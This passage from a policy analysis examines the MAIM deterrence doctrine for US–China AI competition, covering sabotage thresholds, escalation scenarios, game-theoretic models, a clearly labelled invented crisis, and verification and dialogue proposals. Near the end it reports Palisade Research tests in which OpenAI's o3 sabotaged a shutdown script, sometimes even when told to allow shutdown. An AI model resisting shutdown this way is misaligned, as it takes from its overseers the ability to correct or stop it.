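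Even a spy who read all of a company's files might not be able to tell how close it was to AGI, because there is no agreed test for it. The contributors to Kreps and colleagues were not asked to use a common definition. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, far ahead of people in some fields and not in others, so it may never cross a single recognisable threshold. Developers may be unsure too. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, notes that they have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. A finished model can also become considerably more capable when engineers give it better tools or further training.

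Each state also has reasons to mislead the other. AI Frontiers suggests that China might try to avoid sabotage by spreading reports that understate its AI's capabilities.

Errors are likely even with good intelligence, because a real dash for superintelligence would be rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the rival is making one. If it is, the spy agencies raise an alarm 90 percent of the time. If it is not, they still raise one 10 percent of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

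(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14,

or about 32 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false. If sabotage has an even chance of working, q × s from the earlier formula is 16 percent. That is well below the 36 percent at which sabotage with a downside of 0.05 becomes worthwhile, so the government should hold back. A second, independent alarm would raise q to 81 percent and q × s to about 40 percent, just enough to justify sabotage. Truly independent alarms would be hard to get, however, since the same deception might fool both a satellite analyst and a spy.

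A government that thinks AGI will settle the balance of power for decades would be less patient. If it gives the future ten times the weight of the present, the threshold falls from 36 percent to 3.6 percent, and a single alarm is more than enough to cross it. Over ten years in which neither state made a dash, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

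A false alarm could lead one state to attack a harmless cloud service and the other to retaliate. But if a state misses a real warning, its rival could reach superintelligence unopposed, and anyone who expects that to bring lasting domination will consider a false alarm the less serious mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that the race, not MAIM, causes the danger. They are right that two frightened governments could misread each other even without such a doctrine. Their escalation ladder would also help if a false alarm led only to a crashed training run. But a government that has prepared attacks and publicly promised to use them would be under more pressure to act on an alarm than one that has not. Mazarr quotes an earlier essay in which he and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

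### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that "AGI" is too vague to be a red line. They propose acting instead against an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They consider this the most likely way for a state to leap far ahead of its rivals or lose control of its AI.

MIRI thinks fully automated research is about the latest point at which a state could draw the line, because the step from there to a decisive weapon might be too short for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put that step at months to years. If they are right, a rival that needed three months to detect the automated research and decide what to do would have time to act, but it would not if the step took a few weeks. Both views are guesses, because nobody has observed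 such a step.

A state might also approach the line in small steps. AI already does some of the work in AI research, and its share could rise a few percentage points at a time without any one increase seeming worth a war. A company could not easily avoid the line by staying out of AI research, because the skills that make a model good at ordinary programming also make it good at programming AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

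These examples show that a state can deter others without saying exactly what it will do. But everyone would notice a failed power grid, and an aircraft shows up on radar, so the uncertainty in those cases is mostly about the response. With AI, a state may also be unsure whether its rival has done anything at all. The developer may not know that it is close to the line, so it cannot be sure when to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the demand for a precise line, but not the worry that nobody could see a state cross it.

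They hope that inspections will eventually solve this problem, and that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else until its rival let inspectors in, but MIRI thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more generally that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. That is plausible, but until inspections begin, each state would be basing its threats on imperfect spying.

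MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, both of which a rival could watch for. But the US and China crossed these lines long ago, and turning back would mean giving up much of the present AI industry. MIRI is more willing to accept that loss than most governments would be. Its co-founder Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs.

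### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

The threat of sabotage is only as strong as the damage sabotage could do. Sabotage may delay an AI project by hours to months, and bombing by a few years at most if the owner is determined to rebuild. MIRI reports that in exercises where players act as the American and Chinese governments, the two sides have often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides slowed down but did not stop. The exercises are weak evidence because there have been few of them and the players were not risking a real war, but the results fit what is known about recovering from sabotage.

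Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, as long as it delays a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. This answers critics who demand a permanent halt, but only if states can sustain the delay long enough. Repeated sabotage might achieve that, though the victim would learn from each attack.

Another objection comes from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its AI development loses about as much as it would lose from an attack, so it may as well carry on. A little arithmetic shows when this is true. Let V be what a state would gain by winning the race compared with holding back, k the cost of trying, d the chance that its rival stops the project, and x any further damage it suffers if that happens. Racing pays if

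(1 − d) × V > k + d × x.

If the prize V is 1, k is 0.05 and the attack does no other damage, the rival must stop the project at least 95 percent of the time to make racing pointless. No known form of sabotage is that reliable. If the attack does 0.5 of other damage, a success rate of about 63 percent is enough. But if the prize is worth ten times as much and the damage stays the same, the required rate rises back to about 95 percent.

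Deterrence specialists would call the first threat "denial", because it works by making the rival's project fail, and the added damage "punishment". MIRI notes that denial is usually more stable. Since sabotage is not certain to make the project fail, a state that relied on MAIM would probably have to threaten punishment too, which would add the danger of a wider war.

Rehman and colleagues somewhat overstate their case. A state that gave up only fully automated AI research could keep its data centres, its existing models and its income from them, all of which an attack might destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and show its rivals how far it was willing to go.

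The rival must also believe the threat. Mazarr does not find it credible, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the most important data centres are few and large, and that the supply of chips is fragile. Both descriptions are partly true, because an attacker could do a lot of damage by hitting a few giant campuses, but the owner could move its most important work to smaller sites.

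A state that fears sabotage can also make threats of its own. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: making the attack less likely to work, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. He notes that threatening retaliation works poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. China could therefore fairly credibly threaten small acts of sabotage, but these would not stop the United States for long. Missile strikes would do more damage, but the United States would know who launched them, so China would have good reason not to attack this way.

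The legitimacy of threatening sabotage is also disputed. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, perhaps even an act of war, and that sabotage is self-defence. International law does not currently support that claim, because building AGI is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion might change, but this would help in a crisis only if American allies had been persuaded beforehand.

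### How likely China is to act

Writing for IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims about China and the United States and gives a probability for each. Delaney also wrote the critique with Wildeford.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Chinese leaders may not expect present methods to produce superintelligence |
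| If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 percent. In this scenario China attacks, which it would not need to do if the threat alone were enough, so the 25 percent is mostly the chance that deterrence fails at first and force then succeeds.

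The doubt about Chinese beliefs is especially damaging to MAIM. According to IAPS, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese companies may put more effort into other designs, partly because they have fewer chips. If the sceptics are right, China has nothing to attack, and if they are wrong, American superintelligence could take it by surprise. Either way, China would not threaten the United States in time. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, but offer no evidence from China. Even if Beijing followed every step of American progress, it could still fail to foresee how superintelligence would change the balance of power.

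China may also think it can stay close behind by copying American advances or stealing model weights, though its shortage of chips would limit what it gained. The United States could try to reassure China by promising not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, and might build that rule into its models, but China could not enforce the promise once the United States had superintelligence.

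The claim that Washington would give way is perhaps the hardest to judge. IAPS thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and that China might agree to slow its own AI in return. But China has issued many "final warnings" and then done nothing, so Washington might ignore a real one. Gradual escalation would make China's threats more believable, but each step would also make it harder for an American president to back down without appearing to give in to force.

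MAIM could also involve countries other than the US and China. IAPS thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' AI nor steal it.

### Whether either government has adopted it

Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced a doctrine like MAIM. Mazarr writes that neither side "seems to be thinking this way". American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not foresee a moment of great strategic disadvantage. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

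Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the preparations would happen whatever governments think about superintelligence, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on it. Volt Typhoon's years of access to American infrastructure show that China prepares for sabotage, although mostly with Taiwan in mind. Secret preparations give a government the means to sabotage a rival, but they can deter the rival only if it knows about them and understands what would trigger their use. The proponents seem to recognise this, since in TIME they urged the United States to make clear its position on threatening AI projects.

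American analysts are at least moving towards the idea. Stokes wants American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify intervening against a Chinese AGI, which any such doctrine would require. His request suggests that he did not think they had done this yet.

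## How a crisis could escalate and what could restrain it

### Root's games

Two governments can end up sabotaging each other even if both would do better by cooperating. Root shows how in a set of games that RAND published in June 2026. In the first game, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

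The payoffs in this table are illustrative and are not Root's. The first number in each pair is for the United States.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by sabotaging whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing course alone.

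Root then adds "wonder weapons", the destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. These increase both the reward for cheating and the danger of being cheated. In the table, a successful saboteur's payoff might rise from 4 to 10, while the victim's might fall from 0 to −10.

Playing the game repeatedly normally makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose each government cooperates until the other cheats, and then sabotages for good. Let δ be the chance that there will be another round, and T the payoff from sabotaging a cooperative rival. Cooperation survives only if

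3/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

When T is 4, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough, but when T is 10, the chance has to be at least 78 percent. Root nevertheless finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. One possible reason is that a race to AGI may have few rounds left, since the winner might be able to stop the loser from playing again.

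Each side may also strike pre-emptively, only because it fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose mutual sabotage is worth 1 to each side, striking first is worth 0, a side that is struck first loses 10, and each side loses 5 if both strike at once. If p is the chance that the rival is about to strike, waiting is worth 1 − 11p and striking is worth −5p, so striking is better once p is above one in six. If the two sides were cooperating instead and peace was worth 3, p would have to be above three in eight. A state that already suspects its rival of sabotage therefore needs much less evidence of an impending attack before it strikes.

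Root's last version includes dangers that both countries share, which could create the conditions for cooperation. These include misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, and systems that do not do what their makers intended. Suppose that a state that chooses sabotage also rushes its own project. Each rushed project adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would lower both countries' payoffs by 20, an average loss of 2 each. A lone saboteur then gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the rival sabotages, cooperating yields −2 and sabotaging yields −3. Cooperation is now better whatever the rival does, but only if both governments believe the danger is that large.

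Shared danger may not be enough to prevent a race, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race to AGI even though they expect to end up worse off, because coming second would be worse than winning. A government that expected to lose 1 by winning and 5 by coming second would still race, though both governments would prefer that nobody did. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

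*The AI Race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, rejects Root's starting point. It accepts that a nuclear arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma but argues that the AI race is not. The choice of game matters for policy because inspections that proved each side was holding back could end a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe, but not a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

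Root's model has only two players, so it leaves out Russia and the companies that build the AI. A Prisoner's Dilemma also assumes that each side understands the choices and what they are worth. In a real crisis, one government might not know whether the other had sabotaged it.

### A hypothetical crisis

The following invented crisis starts from Stokes's premise that the United States has fallen behind. In exercises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND, a simulated national security adviser led participants through a similar emergency.

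In March 2029 an American newspaper reports that a Chinese company has an AI that does AI research without human help. American officials fear that China is months away from a decisive lead. Chinese officials may know that the system works only on a few kinds of problem, or they may know little more than the newspaper does, because the company has exaggerated its results to get more scarce chips. With the error rates assumed earlier for spy agencies, a single alarm is right about one time in three, so Washington should look for a second, independent source before doing anything else. Beijing could help by letting American scientists test the model on Chinese servers.

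Beijing refuses, and an American agency breaks into the company's network to find out for itself. Chinese security staff discover the intruder in April. The Americans regard this as ordinary spying, and perhaps as a responsible step before a bigger decision. But the Chinese have read American proposals that start with spying, move to sabotage and later turn to bombing. The agency could reduce the danger by staying out of the systems that control training and power. China could remove the intruder and complain in private. Governments often let espionage pass. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that spying allegations about a Chinese associate of Nvidia's former chief executive did not come up when Trump and Xi met in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

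Two weeks later an overloaded transformer catches fire and shuts down the company's main data centre. It is an accident, but it does not look like one. Suppose that such accidents happen in 5 percent of months, and that a saboteur would have an even chance of causing one. If Chinese officials had thought there was only a 1 percent chance that somebody was trying to sabotage the site, the fire would raise it to about 9 percent. Having just caught an intruder, they think the chance was 20 percent, and the fire raises it to

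(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10/0.14, or about 71 percent.

The US government knows it did not start the fire. American analysts see that the site has stopped operating and wonder whether the company has moved its work somewhere secret. The best time to stop the crisis is probably now, before either government has said anything in public. China could wait for its engineers to examine the transformer. The United States could privately deny responsibility and offer whatever evidence it has, although sharing the evidence might mean admitting to the intrusion.

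Instead, China publicly accuses the United States of sabotage and moves the project to a military site. American officials take the move as proof that China is rushing to build AGI. The US president demands on television that China stop training and admit inspectors within ten days. Chinese leaders may believe that giving way once will bring another demand next month. The president may believe that China will back down, and will find it embarrassing to do nothing if it does not. Both governments could back down more easily if the demand were private and had no deadline, or if each country opened one site to the other's inspectors.

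The ten days pass, and American missiles destroy the substations that power two Chinese data centres. Washington tells Beijing that the attack is over. The president believes that a small strike will show resolve without starting a war. Beijing cannot rule out a second wave, and the message might be a trick to delay its response. According to a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), the United States moved to "flexible response" during the Cold War because it wanted options other than all-out nuclear war. Such options are useful, but the other side has to recognise a limited attack as limited. The president could still have held back after asking how long the strike would delay China's AI work. If the weights are backed up and the company can move to other chips, the delay may be a few months. Japan could also have refused to let the United States use its bases.

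China responds by cutting power to part of Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Beijing considers this proportionate because the attack on China also targeted electricity. Americans see hospitals running on generators a few miles from Washington and fear that worse is coming. Intruders with access like Volt Typhoon's could also attack ports or water supplies, and Chinese missiles can reach American bases in Japan and Guam.

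A crisis can end even after retaliation. In June 2025 Iran answered the American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Iran gave warning beforehand, and nobody died. A ceasefire began the next day, though it did not last. Beijing could similarly restore the power and announce that it was finished, and Washington could accept that.

Most crises like this one would probably stop early. If there were an even chance of stopping after each of the first five events, only one crisis in 32 would reach retaliation. But with ten such crises, the chance that at least one would reach it is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27 percent. The chance of stopping probably falls as a crisis goes on, because leaders have less time and more people are angry.

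### Taiwan and its chip plants

China could also put pressure on Taiwan, whose chips American AI companies rely on. The plants of TSMC, the main manufacturer, need a constant supply of electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and can store only about two weeks' worth of natural gas. A blockade could therefore stop production without damaging the plants, and China could lift it in return for concessions.

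A blockade would do little to stop an AGI that was only weeks away. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. Because an advanced chip takes several months to make, many more would be in later stages of production elsewhere or in warehouses. The shortage would hurt most a year or two later.

It would also turn a dispute about AI into one about Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight anyway. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said it did not support "Taiwan independence", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo, a scholar of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that the Taiwan question directly affects strategic stability between the two countries. In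 a crisis over AI, China might hold a naval exercise near Taiwan only to show its anger, and Washington might mistake it for the start of an invasion.

Either side might also fear that the other would destroy the plants. In 2021 two scholars argued in the US Army War College's journal that the United States and Taiwan should deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. Chinese officials who took the threat seriously might instead want to seize the plants quickly.

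### Nuclear risk

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States has made no such promise. The Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. Neither government would want to start a nuclear war over a data centre, so the main danger is that one of them misunderstands a conventional attack.

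States use some of the same radars, satellites and communications for nuclear and conventional war. In a 2018 article, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how this could turn a conventional conflict into a nuclear one. American forces that wanted to bomb a data centre might first disable nearby air defences and the networks behind them. If China also relied on those networks to detect a nuclear attack or command its missile crews, its leaders could conclude that the United States was about to destroy their nuclear forces. They might move mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. American satellites would detect the movement, and American officers would have to decide whether China was protecting the missiles or preparing to fire them.

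A US president could lower the risk by choosing targets far from Chinese nuclear forces and leaving shared networks alone. These limits may make the strike harder and put more pilots in danger. Avoiding shared networks also requires the United States to know which ones China uses for nuclear weapons, and China has good reason to keep that secret.

Fear of AGI makes this misunderstanding more likely. If their communications failed during an AI crisis, Chinese leaders who had read that superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal might suspect that it was disabling theirs.

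### If China is the one behind

In 2026 China is behind, so the same crisis could begin with an American breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* applies the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* to China, which would have reason to fear that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons by cyberattack. MAIM's proponents wrote in TIME that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent."

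China has fewer ways to act than the United States. American bombers and submarines can hit Chinese data centres with conventional weapons from nearby bases and waters. China has little that could hit Virginia or Texas except long-range missiles, and American officers could not tell whether one carried a nuclear warhead until it landed. China therefore has few options against the American mainland between using hackers or agents on the ground and launching an attack that would look like nuclear war. This makes covert sabotage its most likely choice. If that failed, China might act closer to home, where it is much stronger, by threatening American forces in the Pacific or blockading Taiwan.

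The early stages would also differ. American companies talk publicly about their progress, which gives Beijing more information, but some of it is unreliable because a company seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate. If an American company announced that its AI was designing its own successor, Beijing might take this as the start of lasting American dominance, even if Washington considered it a product announcement. China could wait to see what the model can do, since it has usually been able to catch up within months. Washington could let Chinese scientists test the model, or offer to share more of the technology as part of a bargain. If a winter storm then cut power to the data centre, American officials would find it as hard to believe that it was an accident as the Chinese officials did in the first scenario.

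Recent American policy could add to Chinese fears. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. A Chinese planner could conclude that Washington means to widen the gap. In public, though, China's foreign and commerce ministries only said they opposed the move. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the two sides had to manage such differences to prevent further deterioration. This response is typical of a trade dispute and suggests that Beijing does not yet see American AI as an emergency.

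### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller propose making such a crisis less dangerous without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the 1950s, each superpower kept many of its nuclear bombers at known airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. From 1960, missile submarines, which were much harder to find, gave the United States and later the Soviet Union a force that could ride out an attack, meaning absorb it and still respond.

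The AGI Rideout strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with countermeasures against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. With both in place, the United States would have less to fear if a rival got AGI first, and its leaders would have more options. Jackson (2026) similarly calls for resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

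The earlier formula shows how each part would help. When war costs 0.2, an attack is worthwhile only if q × s, the attacker's confidence in the danger times its chance of stopping it, is above 57 percent. If spare chips and backups cut s to 40 percent, even an attacker certain of the danger should hold back. Countermeasures raise the threshold by improving the lagging state's prospects. If they raised its expected share tomorrow from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold would be 100 percent.

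Resilience also weakens MAIM, which depends on each state's ability to disable the other's project. In the earlier example, a state racing for a prize worth 1 would be deterred if its rival had a 70 percent chance of stopping it and would cause other damage worth 0.5. If resilience cut that chance to 30 percent, racing would have a net value of about 0.5. According to IAPS, the hope behind MAIM is that the two countries will increase their AI capabilities slowly and safely together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. A leading state that no longer feared sabotage would have less reason to go slowly.

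*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which AI projects become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that a frightened rival can threaten them only with missiles. It argues that this would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious objection to hardening data centres alone. It is a weaker objection to the whole Rideout strategy, because a rival with good countermeasures of its own has less reason to attack. The most dangerous time would be when the leader's data centres were already secure but the lagging state had no countermeasures against the forces that AGI might produce.

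Some kinds of resilience, such as backups, spare transformers and detailed records of what went wrong, carry less of this risk because they do not stop a rival from watching a project. They would also help a company to work out quickly that a fire was an accident. In the invented crisis, the Chinese government might not have made the accusation if the company could have proved this within a day. On balance the Rideout strategy seems a better basis for peace than MAIM, which works only if each state keeps its AI easy to damage and trusts the other not to damage it by mistake.

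### A pledge not to attack data centres

The two governments could also promise not to attack each other's data centres. India and Pakistan made a similar promise on 31 December 1988, when each agreed not to take, encourage or join in any action to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta, much as Israel had bombed Osirak. The two countries have exchanged lists of the sites, with their latitude and longitude, every 1 January since 1992, including after their 1999 war in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

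The agreement has no inspections, and each country reportedly left a plant off its first list. It has lasted anyway, partly because it requires little of either country. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border, so neither much wanted to do it.

A pledge not to attack data centres could copy the lists. The largest campuses are visible from space, so naming them would reveal little. A missile strike would be an obvious breach, but hacking would be much harder to prove, so the two sides might have to settle for a ban on physical attack. They would also have to decide whether the pledge covers data centres that serve the armed forces, which an enemy would want to hit in a war over Taiwan.

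The hardest problem is that a state would most want to break the pledge when it thought its rival was about to reach AGI. Breaking it would still lose the attacker the trust of other countries and perhaps of its own allies. If this raised the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold for attacking would rise from 57 to 71 percent. A government that was 80 percent sure of the danger and 80 percent sure its attack would work, or 64 percent sure overall, would attack without the pledge but not with it. A government that expected to live under its rival's control for decades would probably attack anyway.

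A ban on physical attack could coexist with a weak form of MAIM, in which states could still threaten covert sabotage. The ban would rule out the strongest threats, which are also the most likely to lead to nuclear war.

### Verifying limits on AI

A limit on AI would reassure a rival more than a promise not to attack, if the rival could check that the limit was being kept. Inspectors could most easily check where the chips are. Each country would declare its data centres and the number of chips in them, and inspectors would compare these declarations with sales records, power use and satellite photographs.

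Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard University, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. They could verify part of the record by rerunning that part of the training. The inspectors would need secure computers for this, because the developer would not let them take away its weights or code.

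Inspectors could detect a large secret training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose China declares a million chips and secretly uses a tenth of them for a banned run. If inspectors examined 50 chips at random, they would have a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one from the secret run, provided the chips' records were accurate. An owner with years of physical access to a chip might find a way to falsify its records.

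Sampling also misses undeclared chips. Because of smuggling, the United States would not initially know how many chips to look for in China. China could have similar doubts about American military stocks. Inspectors would therefore be better at enforcing limits on very large projects, which need a lot of chips, power and staff, than at finding small ones. Better algorithms would gradually make small projects more dangerous, so the two sides would have to keep lowering the limits.

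### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject this whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They argue that China wants an agreement because it plans to cheat while American courts make American companies obey, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

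They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with no change in the equipment for inspectors to see. They also argue that such agreements have a poor record. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces, and other countries knew but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union often broke its arms control treaties too. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 spread nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

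They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent without seeking China's agreement, and to go as fast as possible. They cite estimates that American control over these supplies could last another five to ten years.

Unequal enforcement is a valid concern. An American company that broke a treaty would face lawsuits, and journalists or employees might expose the breach. A Chinese company acting on government orders would face much less of this, so any agreement would need checks that do not rely on Chinese courts.

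Their history is one-sided, however. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites to confirm it. Russia later broke the treaty, but only after those missiles had been destroyed. Missiles, like chips, are easier to count than algorithms, so the treaty is a better precedent for limits on chips than for limits on what a model may do.

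Their alternative also depends on tracking chips. They describe three men charged in Singapore with disguising the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If these leaks make a treaty impossible to verify, they also make export controls unreliable. A treaty would be better in some ways, because it could give inspectors access to sites inside China.

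Going as fast as possible would also give China more reason to expect a decisive American lead. It could worsen a danger that Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe, that of AI models resisting shutdown. In 79 of 100 test runs by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still got round the script in seven. (Dodge and Hochberg say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.) If such behaviour became a serious danger outside the laboratory, it would threaten both countries, the condition under which Root's last game allows for cooperation.

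### The US–China dialogue on AI

The two governments began with dialogue, a much smaller step than arms control. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade talks before the September 2026 summit in Washington, in exchanges that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called candid and constructive. According to the Chinese account of the summit, Xi said that the two sides could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents also agreed on a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents.

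In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Each would use the direct channel to alert the other to serious incidents.

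Xi and Trump were still far apart on regulation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump said that the United States had to be careful with the technology, but that it opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Veja also reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

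The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. Xi's published remarks about human control were more general and did not mention military operations. The agreement resembles one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very hard to verify, because nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. It also would not have stopped anything in the invented crisis, in which people made every decision.

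The incident channel could have helped more. An American official could have used it to deny causing the fire, and a Chinese official could have asked about the intrusion before making an accusation. But a channel helps only if the other side answers, and Chinese officials have not always done so. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for about twelve hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may stay silent because they want to agree on a position first, or because they want to show displeasure.

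The two governments could make the channel more reliable by deciding in advance who will answer, how soon, and which incidents they must report. They could also use it for minor problems, so that officials know one another before a serious one. If each side reported its own large outages within a day, for example, its rival would be less likely to suspect that a secret project caused them. Companies would resist revealing failures that might hurt their share price, and both governments would worry about showing where they were vulnerable. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
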